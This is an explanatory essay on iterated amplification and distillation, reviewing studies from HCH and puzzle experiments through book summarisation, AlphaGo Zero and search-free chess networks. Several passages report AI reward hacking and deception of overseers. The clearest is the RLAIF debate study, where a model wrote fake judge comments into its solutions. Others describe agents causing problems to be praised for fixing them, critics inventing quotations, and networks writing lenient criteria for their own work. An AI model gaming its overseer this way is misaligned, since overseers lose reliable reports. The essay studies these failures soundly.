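A reader of Christiano's scheme suggested a simple way to count. Let the starting agent be a rock, which contributes nothing, and let each label come from one human who makes two calls to the current agent. Write *s*(*n*) for the number of people that the agent imitates after *n* rounds. The team that produces its labels contains one person and two copies of the previous agent, so

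*s*(*n*) = 1 + 2 × *s*(*n* − 1), with *s*(0) = 0.

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or *s*(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1. The agent imitates a tree of people with *n* levels, in which everyone above the bottom level asks two questions. If each person works for an hour, the total working time grows as follows.

| Rounds | People the agent imitates | Total thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 31 | 31 hours |
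| 10 | 1,023 | 43 days |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 120 years |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 122,000 years |

Nobody does the work described in the last two columns. Each label takes one hour of a human's time and two fast calls, in round 30 as in round 1. If each round needs 10,000 labels, thirty rounds take 300,000 hours, or about 150 working years of 2,000 hours. Producing a single round-30 answer with people in place of the agent would take 1.07 billion hours.

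So the method can produce labels for answers that nobody has time to work out. Each round adds the same amount of human work but roughly doubles the amount of thought that the labels represent. The calculation assumes that every distillation is perfect. In practice some errors will pass from one round to the next, and an agent trained for 30 rounds can pick up errors in any of them. The calculation also assumes that two subquestions an hour are enough to make use of so many people. If a problem doesn't split that way, the agent still imitates a billion-person tree, but most of those people may contribute nothing.

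### Imitation and approval

Distillation can work by imitation, where the agent learns to copy the overseer's answers, or by approval, where the overseer's scores are the reward. In either case, the agent can help the overseer. In a December 2014 essay, Christiano noted that the overseer, Hugh, could consult the agent, Arthur, while rating Arthur's proposals, so the training signal would improve as Arthur did.

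*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that repeated training on imitation approaches HCH in the limit of unlimited data, model size and training time, but repeated training on approval in general does not. Training on approval leads to a tree in which models sit between the people. Each model is trained to win the approval of a human who consults an earlier model, which was itself trained to win the approval of a human consulting a still earlier one.

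In the example of the client's email, an overseer with an hour and a few AI helpers would write "offer four o'clock", and an imitating agent learns to write that. An approval-trained agent might propose cancelling the review and sending a written summary, which the overseer would never have thought of but scores higher than four o'clock. This may well be the better decision, but the slow process would not have made it, so anyone who wants speed and no other change has a reason to prefer imitation.

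Imitation has its own weakness when the agent can't do what the overseer does. In one of Christiano's examples, the overseer builds block towers quickly, and 99% of them stay up. The agent is clumsier, and its towers always fall when it builds that fast. It should build slowly, but the overseer never does, so it has no example to imitate. It is more likely to build quickly and fail, because the overseer does that 1% of the time. An overseer who scores the agent's attempts instead can reward it for building slowly.

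Approval can also take less work, since judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. Hubinger thinks it might therefore give a richer training signal, and that models might find ideas no human would have had. But the models might equally learn to produce bad ideas that sound convincing. If the flaws take a long time to show, training on approval will seem to work better than it does. It also directly rewards an agent for fooling its overseer.

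One safeguard is to have the agent maximise only the score for its current answer. Otherwise, another reader pointed out, it might create a problem now in order to be praised for solving it later. Christiano suggested rewarding each step by how much the overseer thinks it improves the situation, V(after) − V(before), so that the agent would lose as much reward by causing the problem as it gained by solving it. The reader answered that when an agent adds up these rewards over many steps, the intermediate values cancel and only V(end) − V(start) remains, so the agent again pursues whatever final situation the overseer rates highest. Christiano replied that this seems fine over short periods, so the safeguard depends on keeping the periods short.

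Training on scores can also approach HCH. Hubinger notes that the human can decide what they would have answered before seeing the agent's answer, then score the agent's answer by how close it comes. This keeps the same target as imitation but lets a person, instead of a formula, judge whether "four o'clock" and "4 p.m. if that suits you" are the same decision. However, the human has to work out an answer first, so this method saves much less work than ordinary approval does.

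Imitation and approval training differ less if the people in HCH are free to do anything. One of them could search through every possible text for the one a colleague would rate highest, and the tree would then contain the same pressure to please that approval training creates. Imitation is safer only if the people being imitated avoid such searches, and someone has to write the instructions that rule them out.

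### Making a few labels go further

Under either signal, the overseer can look at only a small share of the agent's decisions. In *semi-supervised* reinforcement learning, the agent makes many decisions but receives real scores for only a few. A common approach is to train a second model to predict the overseer's scores and use its predictions wherever a real score is missing.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the score that the game or simulator would normally supply. People gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

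Christiano's rule of thumb is that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent, the agent should receive a score on fewer than one decision in ten, or oversight will cost more than the agent itself. If 0.1% of decisions are scored, as in the Atari and robot experiments, the overseer can cost 1,000 times as much, so an agent that takes one second per decision can have an overseer that takes about 17 minutes. For the same agent to be overseen by the day-long deliberation in Christiano's earlier figures, scores would have to be rarer than one in 86,400, which is 86 times rarer than in those experiments. The judgments would also be much harder than judging whether a simulated robot is moving well.

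Arbital's *Efficient feedback* recommends *active learning*, in which the overseer looks at the cases likely to be most informative. It also favours having the overseer compare two outputs rather than score each one. The overseer will want to become stricter as the agent improves, so numerical scores would need continual adjustment, while comparisons stay usable.

*Predicting HCH using expert advice* describes a more formal kind of active learning. Several candidate predictors guess what the person would say, and the system asks the person only when it can't settle on a prediction. If one of the K candidates is correct, the number of requests grows roughly in proportion to K/ε², where ε is the error the designers will accept. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many human answers. According to a later note on the post, the guarantee is "sketchy", partly because it requires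 a candidate that reasons perfectly. A malicious candidate could also do very well on the questions the system uses for comparison, and so eliminate better candidates.

Hubinger points out that the model can also stand in for the human, H, either for a fixed fraction of the time or more often when it is confident. If the model replaced the human on 99% of the labels, the 300,000 hours in the thirty-round example would fall to 3,000, or a year and a half of one person's work. Relying on confidence alone would be risky, because if the model were confidently wrong about the client's email, the human would never check its answer. Some of the human's time has to go to questions picked at random, regardless of how confident the model is.

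## What happened when researchers tried to train on slow judgments?

In the first test of iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues used a short program in place of the human expert. They wanted to know whether the loop would work at all, and chose five puzzles that such a program can split into smaller questions.

### Five puzzles

In each puzzle the agent receives a large set of facts, such as a map of 64 places joined by 128 one-way roads, and answers questions about them. The program can look up single facts and always gets the correct answer. It sends any larger question to the agent.

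| What the agent has to find | How the program splits the question | Calls to the program in training |
|---|---|---|
| Where an item ends up after the same shuffle, repeated up to 63 times | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| The value of one variable in a list of 64 linked definitions | Find the values of the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
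| The label belonging to a connected group of points | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| The distance between two places on a map | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The shuffling puzzle is the easiest to follow by hand. For example, a shuffle of eight items might move the item in position 1 to position 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6 and 6 to 1. The puzzle is to work out where the item that started in position 1 ends up after five shuffles.

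1. The program asks the agent where two shuffles take an item from position 1. The right answer is position 2.
2. It asks where two shuffles take an item from position 2. The right answer is position 5.
3. It looks up where one more shuffle takes an item from position 5, and finds position 8.
4. The agent trains on the question together with the answer "8".

Early in training, the agent usually gets steps 1 and 2 wrong, so the label for five shuffles is wrong too. But the program can work out two or three shuffles entirely from look-ups, so those labels are correct from the start, and the labels for harder questions become correct in turn. Fully splitting a 63-shuffle question would take 30 subquestions and 63 look-ups, but the trained agent answers it in one pass, without subquestions.

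The agent was a small Transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. Six layers processed the facts, and three more answered questions about them. Training ran about ten times faster because the agent could process the facts once and then answer many questions. The researchers started with puzzles of size 8 and raised the size, up to 64, whenever the agent matched at least 85% of its labels.

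For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower than direct training, though it used about twice as much computation per question because it also had to generate the labels. It needed much less expert effort, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, because the model of the expert produced the rest of the labels. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. If a person spent five minutes on each, 24,000 calls would take one working year of 2,000 hours, and 20 million answers would take more than 800 working years.

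As expected, the agent was always less accurate than the team that produced its labels. The team was slightly less accurate on each harder level than the agent was on the level below, because the team needs several correct subanswers. Suppose an agent is right on 99% of two- and three-shuffle questions and copies all later labels perfectly. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, it will be right on 98% of questions at the next level, but on only 85% at the top, where each answer depends on sixteen of these easy questions. So the agent has to answer the easy questions almost perfectly before it can answer the hard ones reliably.

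The map puzzle contains a circular question of the kind that worried readers of HCH. To find the first step from one place to another, the program sends the same question back to the agent, gets a second candidate (sometimes just a random neighbour) and keeps the closer one. Christiano's rocket designer used the same method, where it could let a persuasive but disastrous design take over. In the map puzzle, the program can look up whether a proposed step adjoins the starting point, and persuasion can't make it choose the longer route.

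These experiments didn't test human deliberation, so the researchers said they "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They also trained agents only by imitation, although the researchers expected many important applications to use rewards. In the shuffling puzzle, breaking the question down completely gives the correct answer, so an accurate agent is automatically a faithful one, which isn't the case for the client's email.

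### Predicting people after four minutes' thought

Another project that year used human participants and no decomposition. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could learn to predict considered judgments from many quick ones and only a few slow ones. If someone needs five hours to check the facts in a lecture, millions of such labels are impractical to collect. The same person's impression after 30 seconds takes little time to collect and may still help predict what they would conclude later.

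In one task, participants estimated how likely it was that one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. For example, is the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, less than 15 million? They had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to reach a final one. In the other task, they judged whether statements by US politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The three stages of that task lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could finish early, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds.

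More than 800 people gave over 25,000 judgments, including 18,577 estimates and 7,974 judgments about political statements. The algorithms had to predict each person's final probability. The researchers scored them by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and actual probabilities. To imitate a dataset that is cheap to collect, they hid most of the slow judgments during training. In the harshest version, they kept the slow judgment for only about 3% of the question-and-person pairs.

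| Prediction method | Estimation, all slow labels | Estimation, about 3% | Politics, all slow labels | Politics, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns across people and questions | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
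| Predict the correct answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

Always guessing 50% on estimation questions gave an error of 0.138, a typical miss of 37 percentage points. With all the slow labels, the best method reduced the error to 0.098, a typical miss of 31 points. But the project aimed to manage with few slow labels, and with few the best error was 0.112, a typical miss of 33 points. The gain was even smaller on political statements.

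The last row of the table is for an algorithm that had every right answer and predicted that people would give it with complete confidence. It did worse than one that always predicted 50%, because many people were still unsure or wrong after several minutes. A model trained to be right would therefore have been a poor model of these people's deliberation.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, partly because the slow judgments were only a little more accurate than the fast ones. People who began unsure became more confident with time, but those who began confident seldom changed their minds, so an algorithm could learn little about the effect of thinking. The researchers also couldn't distinguish differences between people from noise. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the best two-thirds may have been equally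 skilled.

The remaining problem was that each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for an algorithm to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. The regression in the table relies on other people's answers to the same question and does not use the wording. It therefore cannot help with a question that nobody has answered, which is where a fast agent would be most useful.

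The researchers recommended tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work slightly improves the answer. They also wanted richer answers than a single probability, such as written reviews. They had tried asking machine learning researchers how useful papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Language models trained on large amounts of text have since made it much easier to use the wording of questions. These models don't help with the first problem, because people's answers improved very little with long thought, so a model can't learn from them what long thought adds.

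### Summaries of books the raters had not read

By 2021 researchers could try decomposition on a real task with human labels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. Their employer, OpenAI, had already used human feedback to train models to summarise short posts and articles. But judging a book summary requires reading the whole book, which the researchers estimated would make each training example more than 50 times as expensive.

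The researchers used a fixed rule to cut each book into passages. A single model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. If each pass shortens the text tenfold, a novel of 100,000 words becomes 10,000 words, then 1,000. People first wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate. They then chose the better of two summaries by the model, and the researchers used those choices to train a second model that supplied the reward.

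People judging an upper-level summary compared it only with the summaries below it, not with the book. If the summary of chapter three left out the murder weapon, they couldn't tell that it was missing. The training label therefore measured how well the model had condensed the text it was given, whereas the ideal judgment would have come from someone who had read the novel.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best version of the model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Some human summaries scored no higher than these, but on average the model's were significantly worse. The model's whole-book summaries also scored lower than its output on any single step, because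 mistakes from every level ended up in them.

Some of the mistakes came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Resentment that builds through a small hint in each chapter could disappear entirely, because no single hint is important enough to include in a chapter summary. Many of the summaries read like lists of events. The best summary from a version trained only by imitation, of Barack Obama's memoir, introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer and then moves straight on to Middle East policy.

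The most awkward result was that training on the upper levels added nothing measurable. The researchers trained one version on only the opening passages of each book, typically ten to thirteen, and the first summary that joined them. It did about as well on whole books as versions trained on every level, and the last of those versions was noticeably worse than the one before it. Skill learned on small pieces did carry over to large ones, which is encouraging, but iterated amplification depends on the agent learning something from each new level of labels that it could not learn from the levels below. The researchers suspected that the upper levels were hard to learn because errors were passed up from the lower levels and the inputs were unlike those the model had trained on.

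The project did support one practical argument for approval over imitation. On single passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, even though making a comparison took people a third as long as writing a summary.

The finished system still worked through the whole tree for every book, because the researchers did not train a model to accelerate the process by summarising a book in one step. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, too few for a whole book. The researchers also expected acceleration to save little computation, because summarising the original passages used most of it.

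### Language models that help with their own training

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly replace the human with another model, which makes it practical to produce slow labels in bulk. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing speed. For each health question, the model in training writes several answers in parallel. A frozen copy of the original model merges them into one answer, from which it writes at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor. A separate model checks each of the original answers against the criteria, and an answer that meets four out of five earns a reward of 0.8. *Compute as Teacher* uses criteria because models judge them more consistently than overall quality. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had also found that checklists made much better training rewards than a single overall rating.

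The slow system here produces several answers in parallel and merges them, and training compresses it into a model that answers once. The researchers trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 health conversations held out from training, using criteria written by doctors. A single answer from a trained model matched or beat the original model's merged answer, with up to nine times less computation. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar reduction in computation by training one model to reproduce the results of a debate among several.

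This is real acceleration, with two reservations. The doctors' criteria measure the quality of an answer, so a fast answer can match the merged answer's score and still give different advice. The slow system also isn't very slow, since it adds only a handful of extra attempts and no outside judgment. The gains run out once the parallel answers become alike, because merging them then adds nothing.

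In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the strongest recent test of assisted labels, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the overseer. In the basic arrangement, the overseer read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of yes votes. In the debate arrangement, the model in training also acted as a critic. It wrote a short critique of the solution before the vote and was rewarded with the share of votes the solution lost. The reward therefore came from the overseer assisted by one call to the current agent, and together these form a small amplified system.

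The team had the correct answers but kept them out of both arrangements, using them only to measure accuracy on new problems.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 72.6% |
| Overseer helped by a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

At peak accuracy, the critic closed 45% of the gap between the unaided overseer and the answer key. With the overseer alone, rewards kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to fool its overseer by writing fake judge or critic comments into its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than two extra points of peak accuracy, because on tasks without an answer key, nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall.

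Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it wrote at length and won almost every time. When they weakened the overseer, the critic invented quotations, and the overseer often accepted them. In mathematics, the overseer also has something definite to check, which it would not have with a judgment about a client's feelings. The agent still reasoned at length before it answered, so the experiment improved the labels but did not make the decisions faster.

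Christiano and colleagues wrote their decompositions by hand in 2018, but later work trains models to divide tasks themselves. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a model learns when to pass part of a task to a new copy of itself, how to word the request and how to combine the results. The copies can delegate in turn, up to a fixed depth. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) also trains the same network to write the criteria for deciding whether delegated work has succeeded. Success on the main task can't be the reward for writing these criteria, because the network could learn to make them lenient and raise its scores without doing better work. Both methods improve the slow system, but the finished agent still delegates when it receives a task, so neither has distilled the tree of delegated work into a quick answer.

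### Do people give better labels with help?

Amplification makes progress only if a person with the agent's help does better than the agent alone. The puzzles could not test this because they had no human in the loop. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was being deceptive and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. They did not train a model on these judgments, but a training run would use judgments like these as labels.

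In one condition, Google's Gemini divided each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The majority view of three people was then 64.5% accurate, compared with 62.5% for people without help and about 63.4% for Gemini alone. In another condition, Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, and people scored 61.7%, below the 65.3% Sonnet achieved alone.

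Gemini's help changed people's accuracy more than the averages show. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, unaided people were right 36.2% of the time, and people with its help only 21.8%. On the questions it got right, help raised their accuracy by 11.5 points. People had moved towards Gemini's answers, including its mistakes. An agent trained on these aided judgments would learn its predecessor's errors as human-approved answers.

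Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't establish that the help caused the differences. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping. The roles were also the reverse of those in Christiano's scheme, because Gemini chose the subtasks. On a set of questions about world cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks before the person saw them, and in 86.5% of those sessions the person had no blanks left to fill.

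## How much slow reasoning have fast networks absorbed?

Board games are easier to study than people's slow judgments because the slow process is a search program. Researchers can run the search on any position and compare it with a network trained on its results. They can measure the network's *strength* (how often it wins) and its *agreement* (how often it picks the same move as the search). Agreement measures fidelity more closely, but most studies report only strength.

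### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe a neural network with two outputs for any position: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation has three steps:

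1. The search follows a line of moves from the current position. It prefers moves with good average results so far, and gives a bonus to moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried.
2. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
3. The search adds this evaluation to the running average of every move on the line.

Promising moves collect more visits, and the visit counts supply the training label. Suppose that the 1,600 simulations visit three moves 1,200, 300 and 100 times. In the simplest setting, the label is then 75%, 19% and 6%. If the network had given those moves 40%, 35% and 25%, training shifts its output towards the search's figures. Training minimises the quantity

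*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual winner of the game (+1 or −1), *v* is the network's prediction of the winner, π stands for the search's move probabilities and *p* for the network's. The middle term is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.

The improved network then guides the next searches, making them stronger and their labels better. Christiano saw this as a working example of his own method. In his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he treats the search as the amplification step and the training as distillation, with a training target that keeps changing.

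The largest version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. With 5 seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing whichever move it rated most likely, reached 3,055. When two players' Elo ratings differ by *D*, the weaker one is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) of the points. A gap of 2,130 means about one win in 200,000 games, though the formula is only a rough guide for gaps this large. The 5-second searches were also more than twelve times as long as the 0.4-second searches used in training, so part of the gap comes from extra search that the network was never trained on.

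A single pass through the newer network was almost as strong as the full search run by AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in October 2015. AlphaGo Fan used 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. So the network had absorbed the equivalent of a 2015 search, but it was still far weaker than its own search. Some such gap is likely at every stage, because whatever improves the network also improves the search that uses it.

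These ratings don't show how often the network chose the search's move, and a stronger player can be worse at predicting another player's moves. In another experiment, Silver and colleagues trained a second network on games by human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player defeated it within a day of training.

Go also suits the method better than the client's email would, because somebody eventually wins every game. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* pointed out that this keeps the network's estimates tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification in general. He also warned that using this kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but he hoped that letting a well-intentioned agent "think longer" might.

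### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had published much the same loop five months earlier under the name *expert iteration*. They used the game Hex, in which two players place stones on a board and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. They also measured agreement.

Their slow expert simulated 10,000 games before each move. They ran it on 100,000 positions and trained one network on the expert's chosen moves alone. A second network learned what share of the simulations had gone to each move. The first network's top choice matched the expert's move 47.0% of the time, and the second's 47.7%. The expert's move was among a network's top three about 65% of the time. (The paper calls these figures errors, but a top-three error can't be larger than a top-one error, so they must be success rates.)

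The two networks agreed with the expert equally often, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Its labels showed when two moves were nearly equally good, so it could give up accuracy in those positions and gain it where the choice mattered. Christiano's bridge example also depended on information about what is at stake.

The second network gained 120 points after training on another 300,000 positions. It matched the strength of the search it had learned from while using a tiny fraction of the computation, winning 87 of their 162 games, which is too close to half to show that either was better.

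It is less clear whether the network also made the same decisions as the search. Anthony and colleagues report how often the two agreed only for the first 100,000 positions, when the networks chose a different move about half the time. Many Hex positions have several good moves, so a different choice may do no harm. Similarly, a client may be as happy with Friday at ten as with Thursday at four, but a model that offers Friday when a week of thought would have led it to offer Thursday has still changed the decision.

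### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied how much training it takes to do without a given amount of search. Jones used AlphaGo Zero's method to train about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He stopped at 9×9 because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly up to that size, so every network could be measured against the same fixed standard. The best networks played about as well as MoHex.

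Jones varied the search on the 9×9 board from one position to 512 and compared combinations of training and search that gave equal strength. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in search compute, down to a single position. By this rule, cutting the search from 512 positions to one would take about 200 times as much training compute.

Training happens once, while the search runs for every decision, so replacing search with extra training saves compute overall only if the model makes enough decisions. Let *T* be the original training compute and *S* the search compute for one move. Ten times the training adds 9*T* and saves 14/15 of *S* on every move, so it breaks even after 9*T* ÷ (14*S*/15), or about 9.6 × *T*/*S* moves. If the original training used as much compute as a million searches, the extra training would break even after about 9.6 million moves.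 An assistant's model serving many offices might make that many decisions, but a model used only for rare decisions never would.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, but suggests the exchange between them is fair because a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. The training compute needed also rises steeply with difficulty. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplied it by about 118,000. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago.

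All of this concerns playing strength. Two players with the same rating can choose different moves, so a network that has replaced a search under Jones's rule may still often choose different moves from the search.

### Chess without search

The chess engine Stockfish examines a vast number of continuations before it moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of Stockfish's judgment a network could reproduce without looking ahead. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would take one machine about 24 years to compute.

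Each label was Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a particular move, sorted into one of 128 bins. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the bin. To play, it rates every legal move and takes the best, so it makes roughly 30 passes per decision but never considers the opponent's reply. The researchers compared it with two other engines, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without 400 simulations of search. (AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela is an open-source version of it.)

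| Network and the slow process behind it | Elo, network alone | Elo, slow process | Share of points the network should score | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network; Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 | 9% | 57 ms; 1,525 ms |
| Leela's move predictor; Leela with search | 2,292 | 2,858 | 4% | 4 ms; 116 ms |
| AlphaZero's move predictor; AlphaZero with search | 1,777 | 2,470 | 2% | 5 ms; 293 ms |

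The network trained on Stockfish is clearly weaker than Stockfish but 27 times faster, and it still solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. It could have memorised few of those puzzles, since only 1.3% of their starting positions were in the training data.

In fast online games against people, the network reached a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that this description is too strong. Online ratings are much higher than ratings from games over a real board, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments.

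Newer networks are stronger and use much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played with search. The network reached 2,374 on the same scale with a single pass per move, using about one fifty-sixth of the computation that the 270-million-parameter network needs. When it rated every legal move instead, it reached 2,466.

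Ruoss and colleagues measured agreement on smaller networks, with 9 million parameters. The version trained to predict a rating for every move chose Stockfish's top move 63% of the time. A version trained directly on Stockfish's top moves did so 57% of the time, even though the test measured exactly what it was trained to do. Part of the gap comes from the amount of data, since one position yields about 30 ratings but only one top move. But copying moves still did worst when the researchers gave every version the same number of labels. They suspect that a top move provides too little information because it leaves out how good the alternatives were. This result favours approval-directed agents, since an agent that learns how the slow process would rate each option may follow its choices more closely than one that learns only the choices.

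Perfect agreement is impossible on such a test because when Stockfish rates several moves equally, the label is an arbitrary choice among them. Monroe and colleagues similarly note that Leela's search is partly random, so two runs could choose different moves. Interpreting a figure like 63% would require knowing how often the slow process repeats its own answer.

The places where the fast network fails are more informative than its average:

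- **Repeated positions.** A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network sees only the current board, so it can't tell that a repetition is coming.
- **Won positions.** Stockfish's labels gave 100% to every move that leads to a forced checkmate, however distant. The network therefore can't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. It sometimes wanders between plans and draws or even loses.
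- **Tactics.** Chess masters who studied its games found that a single tactical blunder explained most of its losses to other programs.
- **Shuffled starting positions.** In a variant that randomises the pieces on the back row, the rating of the 9-million-parameter network fell from 2,054 to 1,539.

The first two failures come from the set-up, because the network lacked some information that Stockfish had and the labels left out a distinction that matters at the end of a game. The researchers patched both problems with extra rules, one of which consults Stockfish. An email model could fail in the same ways if it never saw the previous thread, or if its labels recorded "accept" but not how close the decision was. Blunders and unfamiliar starting positions are harder to patch, because in those cases the network has all the information and still misjudges the position.

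### Right answers that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined one of Leela's networks to see where some of these misjudgments arise. The network has 15 layers, and the researchers worked out which move it would play if it stopped after each one. In many puzzles the winning move ranked first after a middle layer, but later layers replaced it with a worse one.

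The researchers collected 8,648 such puzzles. Most of the winning moves were part of a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When they weakened the later layers' bias toward safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

They also ran the search that would have produced the training labels for these positions, and it favoured the winning move in 99.4% of them. The fast network's choice therefore differed from that of its own slow process almost every time. The researchers selected puzzles that the network gets wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often the two differ in general. But it does show that the errors aren't random. Positions like these probably never came up in training, and the network applied a preference for safety that is usually sound. The assistant's model could make the same sort of mistake if nearly all its training emails ended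 in a polite acceptance.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that copying a search is the wrong way to train a network that will play without one. The move a search picks is only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search on the next turn. The training games also come from a player with search, while the network alone makes weaker moves, which lead to positions it has rarely seen. The researchers took a network that had learned from Leela's search and trained it for about two thousand more steps on the results of games it played against itself without search. It then solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

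A version that practised only on puzzles made the largest gains in tactics but lost about 260 Elo points. Testing only on puzzles would have made it look like the best of the group.

The improved network's new solutions came mostly from near misses. In 71% of the original network's failures, the right move had ranked second, and training never recovered a solution that had started below about 5% probability. Training strengthened what the network had already partly learned from the search. Because this kind of training rewards winning, it doesn't ensure that the network's choices will stay close to the search's. That hardly matters for a chess player, but for a fast agent meant to stand in for a particular deliberation, better results and greater fidelity may require different training.

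### Training quick answers on written reasoning

Language models do most of their slow thinking in text. A model makes one pass through its network for every *token*, or piece of a word, that it writes. A one-word answer therefore takes about one pass, and writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning first adds 10,000 more. The 2025 survey *From System 1 to System 2* uses psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). It likens ordinary language models to System 1 and reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to System 2.

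Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, roughly estimates that a general language model takes 0.5 to 5 seconds to make a decision, while a specialised model that decides in a single pass takes 10 to 70 milliseconds. The specialised models handle questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email is spam or which tool an agent should use next.

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic recipe for turning written reasoning into quick answers. A model answers each practice question several times by a slow method, such as rewording the question before attempting it. The researchers keep the questions on which the answers mostly agree, so nobody has to supply correct answers. They then discard the reasoning and train the same model to give the final answer at once.

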